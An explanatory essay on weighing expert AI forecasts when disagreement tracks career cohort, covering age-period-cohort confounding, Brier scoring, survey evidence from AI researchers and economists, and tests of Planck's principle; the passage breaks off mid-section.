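# Weighing Expert Forecasts About AI When Disagreement Follows Career Cohort

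## What does it mean for expert disagreement to follow career cohort?

Experts' forecasts differ widely on what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, by when, and how it will affect jobs and economic growth. Some of the difference may come from when the experts entered their field. A researcher who finished a doctorate in 2018 and one who finished in 1988 learned different methods and watched different technologies fail, so they may look at the same evidence and give different odds.

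Disagreement between career cohorts is a practical problem for anyone who has to report a single number. Suppose a government economist needs one probability for an event that early-career specialists think is fairly likely and senior specialists think is very unlikely. A simple average favors whichever group sent in more replies. Siding with one group assumes that experience makes forecasts better or worse. Each choice depends on a belief about why the groups differ, which is harder to find out than it may seem.

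### Age, period and cohort

A cohort is a group of people who went through the same event at about the same time. The demographer Norman Ryder made the idea central to the study of social change. In his 1965 essay *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder, 1985), he argued that societies outlive their members because new birth cohorts keep arriving, and that each arrival is also an opportunity for change. The word also covers groups that people join later in life, such as a new class of graduate students or new employees, as the encyclopedia article *Cohort Change* points out. A career cohort consists of people who trained in, or entered, a field in the same period. Someone who moves into AI at 45 belongs to the same career cohort as a 25-year-old who starts that year.

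Disagreement follows career cohort to the extent that knowing when an expert trained helps you guess their forecast. Such a pattern can arise in more than one way. An age effect comes from how old people are or how long they have worked; perhaps everybody grows more cautious after two decades in a job. A cohort effect comes from when people trained, and it stays with them. A period effect comes from what year it is, as when a startling new AI system comes out and experts of every age raise their estimates.

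The trouble is that a fixed sum links the three:

year observed = year of training + years since training

In a single survey, the year an expert trained determines how many years have passed since, so the survey can't separate the effects of the two. In a made-up survey from 2026, experts who trained in 2016 put the chance of some event at 30%, and those who trained in 1996 put it at 20%. Forecasts might drop by 5 points with every decade of work, or each later decade of training might add 5 points for life. Both explanations fit the numbers. A bigger sample would not help, because everyone who trained in 2016 is ten years past training in 2026.

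The obvious remedy is to repeat the survey later. The table shows what a second survey in 2036 would find under each of these explanations and one other.

| Year of training | 2026 survey | 2036, age effect only | 2036, cohort effect only | 2036, cohort effect plus a 5-point fall for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| 2016 | 30% | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| 2026 | not yet in the field | 30% | 35% | 30% |

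Ideally, the second survey goes to the same people, which makes it a panel. With a fresh sample, the average for the 1996 group could change just because pessimists had left the field. A panel can also distinguish a pure age effect from a pure cohort effect, since nobody's answer changes under a pure cohort effect.

But the last column of the table is identical to the age column, and it would stay identical however long the panel ran. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) gives the general rule. Write the forecast as a sum of three straight-line trends, one each for age, period and cohort. Now raise the age and cohort slopes by any amount *s* and lower the period slope by the same *s*. The change to every forecast is

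*s* × (years since training + year of training − year observed) = *s* × 0 = 0

so the data look exactly as before. In the table, *s* is 5 points per decade.

A panel still helps in two ways. If it runs every month and forecasts jump in a single month across all cohorts, that is a period effect, since nobody's career got noticeably longer in that time. A panel can also show whether a bend or break in forecasts follows cohort or age, because only straight-line trends cancel like this. Suppose there is a sharp break between people who trained before and after 2012. In 2026 it is at 14 years of experience. In 2036 it will be at 24 years if it is a cohort effect, but still at 14 if it is an age effect.

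Some statisticians think trying to separate age, period and cohort effects is misguided. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) gives an algebraic argument for this view. Cohort equals period minus age, so a curved cohort trend contains the term (period − age)², which expands to period² − 2 × period × age + age². The middle term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of the year depends on how old people were at the time. That seems close to what people usually mean by cohorts in AI. Deep learning, the method behind today's systems, took over the field in the early 2010s, when some researchers were students and others were professors with laboratories built on rival methods. On this view, a cohort effect is the lasting effect of an event that reached people at different stages, so looking for one means identifying the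 event and the stage at which it reached each group.

### Probabilities, medians and scores

Most of the forecasts at issue are probabilities, and surveys often summarize a group's answers with the median, the middle answer when all are ranked. The median can differ from the average. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy professionals, 38 superforecasters (people with a documented record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The economists gave an average probability of 14.0% to "rapid" AI progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Their median was 10.0%, because high answers raise the average but have little effect on the median.

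"Median" has a second meaning in the same survey. For a quantity such as economic growth, each person gives the value they think the actual figure is equally likely to fall above or below. That value is the person's own median, and the researchers then take the median of those values across people.

How good are such forecasts? One test is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Things that a calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely happen about one time in five. Another is the score that carries the name of Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade a forecast. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens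 and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower is better. (Some authors also add the squared gap for the event *not* happening, which doubles every score.)

Here is a worked case. Twenty questions come up, and ten of the events happen. One forecaster says 50% every time. The gap is always 0.5, so the score is 0.25. Another says 80% on ten questions, of which eight come true, and 20% on the other ten, of which two come true. Sixteen of this forecaster's gaps are 0.2 and four are 0.8, which gives

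(16 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 20 = 0.16

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, and only one of them is any use. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the same point about rain: quoting the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula that separates the two qualities:

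Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. Both forecasters above have a miscalibration of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.25. The one who always says 50% has a resolution of 0. The other has a resolution of 0.09, so that forecaster's score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

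The Brier score also rewards honesty. It is strictly proper, which *Calibration in Context* (2026) defines as having the best expected value when the forecast equals the true probability. Someone who believes the chance is 30% expects a score of 0.21 for saying 30%, and a worse 0.25 for saying 10% to sound sober. This matters if senior and junior people feel different pressures about what they can say in public. But the incentive only works if someone eventually scores the forecasts, and questions about AI in 2040 or 2050 take a long time to settle.

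### Capabilities, effects and values

Two experts who seem to disagree about AI may be answering different questions. Karger and colleagues separate the questions of how far AI capabilities will advance, what that will do to the economy, and what policy should follow. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank RAND, similarly distinguishes between a capability existing, being widely used, and transforming society. In its example, a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

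Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much of economists' disagreement is about AI's capabilities and how much is about its economic effects. Each economist gave a probability for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. They also gave low, middle and high forecasts for several economic quantities, both overall and assuming rapid progress. The researchers used these answers to fit a distribution for each person, work out what that person must expect if progress is not rapid, and split the total variance (the spread of possible outcomes) into parts.

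One of the quantities was labor-force participation, the share of people aged 16 and over, outside the military and institutions, who have a job or are looking for one. For participation in 2050, 39.7% of the variance came from economists disagreeing about the effects of a given level of AI progress, and 0.2% came from disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

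Some arithmetic makes the 0.2% less startling. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. Their median forecast for participation in 2050 is 59.2% under slow progress and 55.0% under rapid progress. Moving from 6.7% to 20% therefore shifts the expected rate by only about half a point, while the forecasts have a standard deviation of 6.7 points. Disagreement about capabilities would matter much more in a group whose estimates of the chance of rapid progress ranged from 5% to 80%, and who expected rapid progress to have much larger effects. Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may miss the most extreme believers in rapid progress, and that two people could read the same scenario differently, which would make a disagreement about capabilities look like one about effects. The result is decent evidence about economists but weaker evidence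 about the people building AI systems.

Cohorts could also easily differ on how bad a given outcome would be. That is a value judgment, so no event in 2040 could be used to score its accuracy. In the same survey, the public and the economists made fairly similar predictions for growth and participation, yet 57.1% of the public supported a government job guarantee, against 13.7% of the economists. Some of that gap may reflect different beliefs about what a job guarantee would do, but some of it very likely reflects different values. Personal stakes can differ too. A 28-year-old and a 63-year-old might agree exactly on how many jobs AI will remove by 2040, and the 28-year-old would still have more reason to worry. A question like "how concerned are you about AI?" mixes forecasts with values and personal stakes, so a gap between young and old on it doesn't prove that their forecasts differ.

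### An invented example

A fictional case with fixed numbers makes the problem easier to work with. The question is whether US labor-force participation will fall below 55% by 2040, meaning that the average for some calendar year up to and including 2040 is under 55%. Sixty experts answer:

| Group | Number of experts | Each one's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in 2012 or later | 45 | 40% |
| Trained before 2012 | 15 | 10% |

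These figures are made up and don't show whether real AI experts split this way. Real groups are never this uniform, but everyone in each group agrees here so that cohort is the only issue left to discuss.

Only 26% of the economists who answered Karger and colleagues' survey had more than twenty years of experience, compared with 57% of the pool the survey sampled from. When forecasts differ by cohort, who responds can change the result.

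A 55% participation rate is a demanding threshold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put labor force participation at 61.8% in November 2026, down from 62.5% a year earlier. A drop to 55% would mean about 19 million fewer people in the labor force at today's population. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the Karger survey, reports that the annual rate was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had jobs, and that the Congressional Budget Office projects roughly 62.2% for 2050. The median forecast for 2050 among the economists surveyed was 58.3%. So even the older group's 10% is a serious warning.

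The younger group's 40% forecast and the older group's 10% forecast could come from a disagreement about AI capabilities or about their effects. Suppose participation can't fall this far without rapid AI progress. If the groups disagree about capabilities, both might think rapid progress would bring an 80% chance of the fall, while the younger group gives rapid progress a 50% probability and the older group gives it 12.5%. If they disagree about effects, both might give rapid progress a 50% probability, while the younger group expects the fall in 80% of those cases and the older group in 20%. Settling each dispute would require different evidence.

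The example also can't show whether the gap is an age effect or a cohort effect, because it is a single survey. The outcome in 2040 would be only limited evidence about which group forecasts better. If participation stays above 55%, the older group scores 0.01 and the younger group 0.16. If it falls below, the older group scores 0.81 and the younger group 0.36. One group will look better, but an event with a true probability of 10% sometimes happens, so a single question can't show whether either group is calibrated.

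## Do AI experts' forecasts really divide by age or career stage?

The two cohorts in the invented example differ by 30 percentage points. None of the surveys described here found a split that large among real experts. Few of them compared experts by age or career stage, and those that did found small differences or none, usually with too few people to rule out a moderate gap.

### The AI Impacts surveys

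The most direct tests come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In 2016 it contacted the 1,634 researchers who had published at the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. The 2022 survey went to a random half of the researchers publishing at the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey added four more venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports 738 responses (17%) for 2022 and 2,778 (15%) for 2023.

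The main question is when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that machines working alone can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three year-probability pairs. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and average the curves.

In the 2016 survey, where researchers had taken their first degree predicted the dates they gave, but the length of their careers and their citation counts did not. Those who had studied in Asia put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence about 30 years away, compared with about 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The 2023 survey found the same pattern with a smaller regional gap. Grace and colleagues divided respondents into four equal-sized groups by time in the field, and again by citations, and found no significant effect of either on the forecast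 date. People with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years sooner than everyone else.

How much a null result like that can rule out depends on how many people were compared. The regional comparison used 1,609 people, but the one by time in the field used only 208, or about 50 in each quarter. The estimated gap between the newest and the most experienced quarter is therefore about three and a half times as noisy as the estimated gap between Asia and the rest. The test could easily have missed an 11-year difference between newcomers and veterans. The null results from 2016 and 2023 make a very large gap unlikely, but they don't establish that there is none.

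Two effects could also cancel out when a single year's survey finds no difference between career stages. Each later cohort might be more bullish about AI for life, while everyone also grows more bullish with experience. Newcomers and veterans could then give the same forecast in any single survey. This matters for explaining why experts believe what they do, but much less for combining their forecasts today, when the groups agree.

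The 2023 survey has better data on a different question, how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. Overall, 57.8% gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%. The table shows the corresponding share for respondents who met three successive thresholds on each of three measures of seniority.

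| Measure of seniority | Lowest bar | Middle bar | Highest bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in current field (5+, 10+, 20+) | 54.4% | 51.4% | 48.0% |
| Started a PhD by (2018, 2013, 2003) | 58.8% | 58.5% | 54.7% |
| Citations (100+, 1,000+, 10,000+) | 62.3% | 59.0% | 56.3% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect. This fits the bottom two rows, but the top row looks like a modest trend. The top row also understates the contrast because the groups overlap. Somebody with 25 years in the field counts in all three columns, and newcomers appear in none. Half of the respondents had worked in their area for five years or less. If about half of the sample falls in the "5+" group, the share among people with less than five years must be about 61% to give the total of 57.8%. That would put newcomers 13 points above people with 20 or more years.

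The trend is still uncertain. The table doesn't give the size of each group, and the survey has few veterans, since the median respondent has five years in their area. If the 20-year group had 100 people, the margin of error on its 48% would be about 10 points either way.

In the first two rows, starting a PhD by 2003 and having 20 years in the field in 2023 both identify veterans of about two decades, yet the shares are 54.7% and 48.0%. A likely reason is that the PhD group includes people who started in another subject and moved into AI later. Years in the field is the better measure of career cohort, and it shows the larger difference.

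A 13-point gap in the share of people above a threshold can also reflect a much smaller gap in their forecasts. The median answer for an extremely bad outcome was 5% across the whole survey. If 48% of veterans gave at least 5%, the median veteran gave something a little lower, perhaps 3% or 4%. Forecasts differed at least as much between other groups. On a separate question about extinction, the median was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. It was 10% among people who had graduated in Asia and 5% among graduates from North America and Europe.

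Wording mattered more than anything about the respondents. Half of them gave the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and the other half gave the years by which it would reach certain probabilities. The first version put an even chance 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. Asking about the automation of all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116. Grace and colleagues take these effects as a sign that even the averages are a poor guide to the truth. Comparing a survey of mostly young researchers with a differently worded survey of mostly older ones would therefore be close to worthless for judging whether cohorts disagree.

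### Who declined to answer

The AI Impacts surveys could also miss a cohort gap if senior skeptics refuse to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), turned down the 2023 invitation, objecting that too many questions took existential risk as their starting point. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities of extinction treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are.

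If other senior people feel as Dietterich did, the veterans who remain in the sample are the ones more at ease with the questions, and they will look more like the newcomers than veterans in general do. There is some evidence that other senior people do feel this way. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't, and found that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as invited researchers overall.

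The senior researchers who didn't respond may just have been busier. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. People who clicked through to the earlier surveys could have guessed what this one would ask, but there is no sign that enthusiasts responded in large numbers, since only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Dietterich's objection is a good reason to distrust the exact size of the extinction numbers, but a weaker reason to think the survey missed a large cohort gap, because the missing seniors would need to be both numerous and very different from the seniors who answered.

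### Earlier polls and the idea of a personal deadline

A poll that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 comes close to testing whether forecasts differ by seniority. They sent the same questions to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. One group was the 100 most cited authors in AI, of whom 29 replied. Another was people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. The median top-cited author gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, while the median conference-goer gave the same chance by 2040.

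The ten-year difference is noticeable, but seniority explains it poorly. People who attend a conference on general AI probably already believed in it. A third group, the members of a Greek AI association, also said 2050, though they have no special claim to eminence.

The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey covered researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. According to Grace and colleagues, 327 people from a target population of 6,323 took part, and 36% of them agreed it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents only agreed or disagreed, and someone who thinks the chance is 2% might agree along with someone who thinks it is 60%, so the question can't show how much forecasts differ between career cohorts.

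Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that people who predicted some wonderful technology tended to put its arrival just before the end of their own expected lives. The writer Kevin Kelly later named this pattern the Maes-Garreau law after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. If it held for AI, a 60-year-old might predict human-level AI in about 20 years and a 30-year-old in about 50. Older people would then have shorter timelines, contrary to the usual picture of them as more cautious than the young.

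Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To*, tested the law on a collection of published predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. For each predictor whose age was known, they compared the predicted date with the predictor's estimated life expectancy. The law implies that the dates should cluster just before the predictors' deaths, but they found no such cluster. Instead, more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

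These predictions were public statements, often by people who liked making predictions, so they are weak evidence of what the typical researcher thinks. The result still removes one reason to expect a split by age. It also fits the AI Impacts surveys, where researchers at every career stage gave similar dates.

### Economists

Karger and colleagues' survey has the best information on who failed to answer. They built their economist sample from people who had written on AI, growth and technology, speakers at events on AI and the economy, staff of leading departments and a list of well-known names. An AI agent and human assistants then searched the web for the age, experience and other details of participants and non-participants.

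The 69 economists who responded were much less senior than the group the researchers sampled from. Of the respondents, 59% were under 45, compared with 36% of the full group. Only 10% had more than 10,000 citations, compared with 26%, and the well-known economists made up 3% of respondents, compared with 11% of the full group. Respondents were also less likely to be from North America (35%, compared with 55%).

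Karger and colleagues corrected for two of these differences, years of experience and continent, by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. The most heavily weighted economist counted about 13 times as much as the least heavily weighted, and more than four times as much as the average. The table shows how the correction changed the median forecasts.

| Economists' median forecast | Unweighted | Reweighted |
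|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2030 and 2050 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Annual GDP growth, 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Labor-force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| Labor-force participation, 2050 | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| Labor-force participation, 2030, if AI progress is rapid | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Labor-force participation, 2050, if AI progress is rapid | 58.0% | 55.0% |

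Giving more weight to experienced and North American economists made the growth forecasts more conservative and the participation forecasts more extreme. Senior economists may therefore expect both less growth from AI and fewer people in work, so it would be wrong to say that they expect less change from AI overall.

In the invented example, the older experts think participation is unlikely to fall below 55%. Among these real economists, the correction toward more experience lowered the forecast for a world of rapid AI progress to exactly 55%. This is the only evidence here about the same quantity, and more experience went with a lower forecast, the opposite of the pattern in the example.

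This evidence is weak, though. The researchers applied the two weights together and did not publish their separate effects, so continent could account for the whole change. The question is about the US economy, and an economist in Chicago may know more than one in Berlin about how fast the American population is aging.

Some arithmetic gives a rough idea of the size of the gap that could be involved. The weights raised the share of economists with more than 20 years' experience by 31 points. Suppose that experience explains the whole 1.7-point fall in the forecast for 2050, and that medians move the way averages do. Then the veterans' forecast was lower than everyone else's by

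1.7 / 0.31 ≈ 5.5 points

If continent explains all of it, the same calculation gives 1.7 / 0.20 = 8.5 points between North American economists and the rest. The gap by experience could be almost anything from zero to a bit over 5.5 points, or more if the two effects worked in opposite directions. Medians also don't move as smoothly as averages. People tend to give round numbers such as 55% or 60%, so a small change in weights can make the median jump from one to the next.

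Based on the survey's variance figures, economists' disagreement about participation in 2050 has a standard deviation of roughly 4.2 points. If the veterans' forecast really was 5.5 points lower, experience would account for about a third of that disagreement. That would be a substantial effect, but most of the disagreement would still be between economists with similar experience.

Among the economists in Karger and colleagues' study, disagreement about the chance of rapid AI progress accounted for almost none of the variance in participation forecasts. Any cohort gap in those forecasts would therefore have to come mostly from different views about the economy. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress can matter much more, as in the example Karger and colleagues use to explain how they split up the variance. Two invented forecasters have similar views on what rapid progress would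 do to growth, but one gives it a 40% chance and the other 10%. The difference between the rapid scenario and the others then accounts for 89% of the variance, much of it because the two disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

### Differences between groups and within them

Karger and colleagues also compared economists with AI professionals, superforecasters and the public, and concluded that differences between the groups were small compared with disagreement within each one. They defined the groups by occupation, but the groups also differ a lot in age, so the comparison is a crude test of whether forecasts divide by age. Nearly nine in ten of the people who worked in the AI industry or on AI policy were under 45, while at least six in ten of the superforecasters were 45 or older.

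If AI progress is rapid, the median AI professional expects annual growth of 5.3% by 2050, and the median superforecaster, from the older of the two groups, expects 4.0%. Their forecasts for labor force participation are almost the same, at 54.0% and 54.6%. When the question doesn't assume rapid progress, the AI professionals expect higher participation in 2050 than the superforecasters do, 60.0% against 58.2%.

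None of this isolates the effect of age. AI professionals work with the technology every day, some have a financial stake in its success, and they chose their jobs. If any of that explains the 1.3-point difference in forecast growth, a 60-year-old at an AI company would be more optimistic than a 30-year-old superforecaster. Comparing people of different ages in the same job would be a useful test, but the sample is too small to do this well. The AI industry group had 27 people, and only about two were known to be 45 or older.

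The best-known disagreement in the field doesn't follow age either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. All three had finished their doctorates by 1991, and they worked on closely related ideas for decades while most of the field doubted them. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun has publicly dismissed such fears. Three people can't show that cohorts agree on average, but they do show that researchers who trained around the same time, pursued similar ideas and had similar success can still disagree.

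### Surveys that looked elsewhere

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is one of the largest of AI researchers, with 4,260 usable responses. In the summer of 2024 they wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and 7.6% responded. Their main, open-ended question was what one thing worried respondents most about AI. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, and only 3% named existential risk.

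They then tested whether the worries varied with gender, sector, optimism, belief that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and a view of the public as ignorant about science. The researchers did not test career stage. They had asked for people's highest degree, so they could have compared the 71% with a PhD to the rest as a rough substitute, but they didn't.

The 3% figure also doesn't contradict the AI Impacts numbers, because it comes from a question about priorities. A researcher may think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. So even a clear split by career stage on that question would not have been a split in forecasts.

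O'Donovan and colleagues describe other surveys with the same limit. One, of 475 AAAI members, found that 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. That figure covers the members as a whole, so it can't be attributed to an older, academic generation. Comparing it with the views of young staff at AI companies would also mix differences in age with differences in employer and research interests. Another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, looked at whether attitudes to risk were linked to political ideology, deference to scientific authority or news habits.

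Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a more recent survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. Because this is a policy preference rather than a forecast, a breakdown by career stage would show who wants to slow down, but not whether young and old researchers disagree about what is coming.

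### How large a gap does the record support?

The AI Impacts result for time in the field allows a rough estimate. There were about 52 people in each quarter. Suppose their probabilities that high-level machine intelligence will be feasible by some given year have a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a wide spread. The standard error of the difference between two quarters is then

30 × √(2/52) ≈ 6 points

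The researchers could hardly have missed a true gap of 30 points, like the one in the invented example, because it would be five standard errors wide. But they could easily have missed a true gap of 10 points, which would be less than two standard errors wide.

The average forecasts of newer and more experienced AI researchers seem to differ by between zero and about 10 points. The small trend in answers about extremely bad outcomes suggests that newcomers give somewhat higher probabilities of disaster. Newer and more experienced economists may differ by a few points in their forecasts of the participation rate, and the experienced ones may be more pessimistic. People at the same career stage disagree with each other by more than any of these gaps.

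This estimate has two weaknesses. First, the test on AI researchers dates from 2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. If newcomers and veterans reacted differently to that progress, a gap could have opened that the surveys described here would not show. Second, very experienced researchers are rare in these samples and less likely to reply, so the estimate mostly compares people with a few years in the field with people who have ten or fifteen.

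Someone whose own panel splits 40% to 10% should therefore first check how they recruited it. If the younger members all came from AI companies and the older ones from university economics departments, the split probably reflects their jobs rather than their ages.

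## Do older scientists resist new ideas, and does turnover decide which ideas win?

When career cohorts disagree, people often turn to the history of science for a reason to side with the younger one. The best-known version of this argument is Planck's principle, often paraphrased as "science advances one funeral at a time". The physicist Max Planck wrote in his *Scientific Autobiography*, published in English around 1950, that a new scientific truth "does not triumph by convincing its opponents", but because they eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it.

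The principle combines two claims. The first, late acceptance, is that older scientists take longer than younger ones to adopt a new idea, or never adopt it. The second, replacement, is that fields change mainly because some people leave and others arrive, while few individuals change their minds. Either claim could be true without the other. Older scientists might take five years longer than their juniors and still all accept the idea before they retire. Or age might make no difference because scientists of every age stick to what they learned first, so only new arrivals could change the field.

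Planck was writing about scientific truths, so he assumed the young side was right. Someone weighing a 40% forecast from younger experts against a 10% forecast from older ones can't make that assumption.

### Did older scientists accept new ideas later?

Charles Darwin expected older scientists to resist new ideas, and in *On the Origin of Species* he put his hopes in "young and rising naturalists". David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in 1978 with a sample of 67 scientists. Ten years after Darwin's book came out, 50 had accepted his theory. Their average age was 39.6, compared with 48.1 for those who had not.

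That gap is in the direction Planck would have predicted, but age is a weak guide to whether any one person accepted the theory. Age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance, according to a 2020 review of work on age and science by the research blog Nintil. If ages roughly followed a bell curve, more than a fifth of the holdouts were younger than the average accepter. Among those who accepted the theory, age also made no difference to how early they did so.

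Other cases fit Planck less well. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier was pleased to see young people taking up his new chemistry, which replaced the phlogiston theory of burning, without prejudice. But the sociologist H. Gilman McCann found that the early converts were middle-aged. Diamond found in 1980 that age was only a weak factor in who accepted cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history. Peter Messeri's 1988 study of plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates, found that older geologists adopted it sooner, the reverse of Planck's pattern. Bao, Lu and Li suggest in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) that senior people may have broader experience to draw on, or less to lose by taking a risk late in a career.

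In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin review these tests and find little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept a revolution. They argue that real revolutions are rare and hard to ignore, so resisting one harms scientists of any age. Age could still matter more in ordinary disputes, where the evidence is less decisive and taste can play a larger part.

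The largest collection of cases does show an age effect. The historian Frank Sulloway studied 28 scientific controversies between 1543 and the 1960s, with almost 4,000 participants. Scientists younger than average were 1.6 times as likely as older ones to support the new idea, and supporters were on average 14.6 years younger than opponents.

The disputes varied widely around that average, though. At one extreme, the correlation between age and acceptance of Sigmund Freud's psychoanalysis was −0.50, meaning that younger people were much more likely to accept it. At the other extreme, the correlation was +0.09 for the 19th-century campaign against spontaneous generation, the belief that living things can arise from lifeless matter. With only 43 people, that is indistinguishable from zero. Older scientists were probably somewhat slower on average to accept new ideas, but knowing that a dispute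 is about a new idea is little help in predicting how large the age gap will be, or whether there will be one.

### Did fields change by replacement?

Darwin's theory spread too fast for replacement to be the main cause. Suppose careers last 40 years and a field stays the same size, so that about a quarter of its members leave each decade. If nobody ever changed their mind and every newcomer accepted the new idea, acceptance would reach 25% after ten years and 75% only after thirty. In the sample of 67, acceptance reached 75% after ten years. Some of those 50 accepters were young enough in 1859 to have had little to unlearn, so not all were converts in a strong sense, but their acceptance didn't depend on older scientists dying.

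Replacement can work much faster in a growing field such as AI, because newcomers can outnumber established researchers before any of them leave. AI Impacts drew its surveys from authors at the two leading machine-learning conferences, and that pool grew from 1,634 in 2016 to about 8,700 in 2022, judging by the number of replies and the response rate. Even if everyone in the first group was still publishing there, more than 80% of the second group was new. The field's average opinion could therefore shift a lot without anyone changing their mind. Conversion would show up as experts revising their own forecasts.

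The rise of deep learning is the closest historical case to the present dispute, since it happened in the same field and many of the same people are still in it. Bao and colleagues followed 5,359 researchers who had published at those two conferences between 2003 and 2012. On average, they had been publishing for more than a decade when deep learning took off in 2013, after a system called AlexNet beat its rivals at recognizing images. For each researcher and year, the team compared the text of new papers with that of earlier ones and scored their similarity from 0 to 100, a measure they call persistence.

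More productive researchers stayed closer to their old work, as did people in long-standing teams. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with about three more points of persistence. After 2013, ten more points of persistence were associated with papers ranking about 1.8 percentile points lower in citations, although persistent researchers also published more. This modest citation gap was near zero until 2015 and then grew. When Bao and colleagues matched persistent researchers with similar but more flexible ones, the gap shrank to about one point and could have been due to chance.

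These results concern status and habit rather than age. The main analysis compares each researcher with themselves from year to year, so it can't show whether a 60-year-old adapted more slowly than a 35-year-old. It also can't show what researchers believed, since someone may be quite sure that deep learning works but keep using older methods because those reliably produce papers.

The turnover in this cohort doesn't fit Planck's account. The number of members publishing at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Some of that drop comes from how the sample was chosen, since researchers had to publish by 2012 to be included. Those who stopped appearing mostly had fewer papers, fewer citations and shorter careers. The eminent researchers mostly stayed, and many lost influence while still active, as the expertise that had made them eminent lost its value.

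### What happens after a star scientist dies

Azoulay and colleagues tested Planck's idea by studying the deaths of elite scientists. They identified 12,935 such scientists in American medical research, based on funding, citations, patents, prizes and membership of the national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

The researchers then defined the subfields each star had worked in. In the life sciences, the head of the laboratory is listed as the last author. For every paper on which a star was last author in the five years before death, the researchers used a search tool in PubMed, the main database of medical research, to collect papers on the same topic. The tool uses keywords, titles and abstracts, and ignores citations. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, had 12 such papers, so he contributed 12 subfields.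 One of them, on how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total.

Subfields grow and shrink anyway, so a change after a death proves little by itself. The researchers therefore matched the dead stars' papers with papers from the same journal and year that had a similar number of authors and citations, and whose last author was a living star within five years of the same age. This gave them 31,142 comparison subfields. They measured the effect of a death as the change in the dead star's subfields minus the change in the matched ones over the same years. The two sets had moved in parallel before the deaths.

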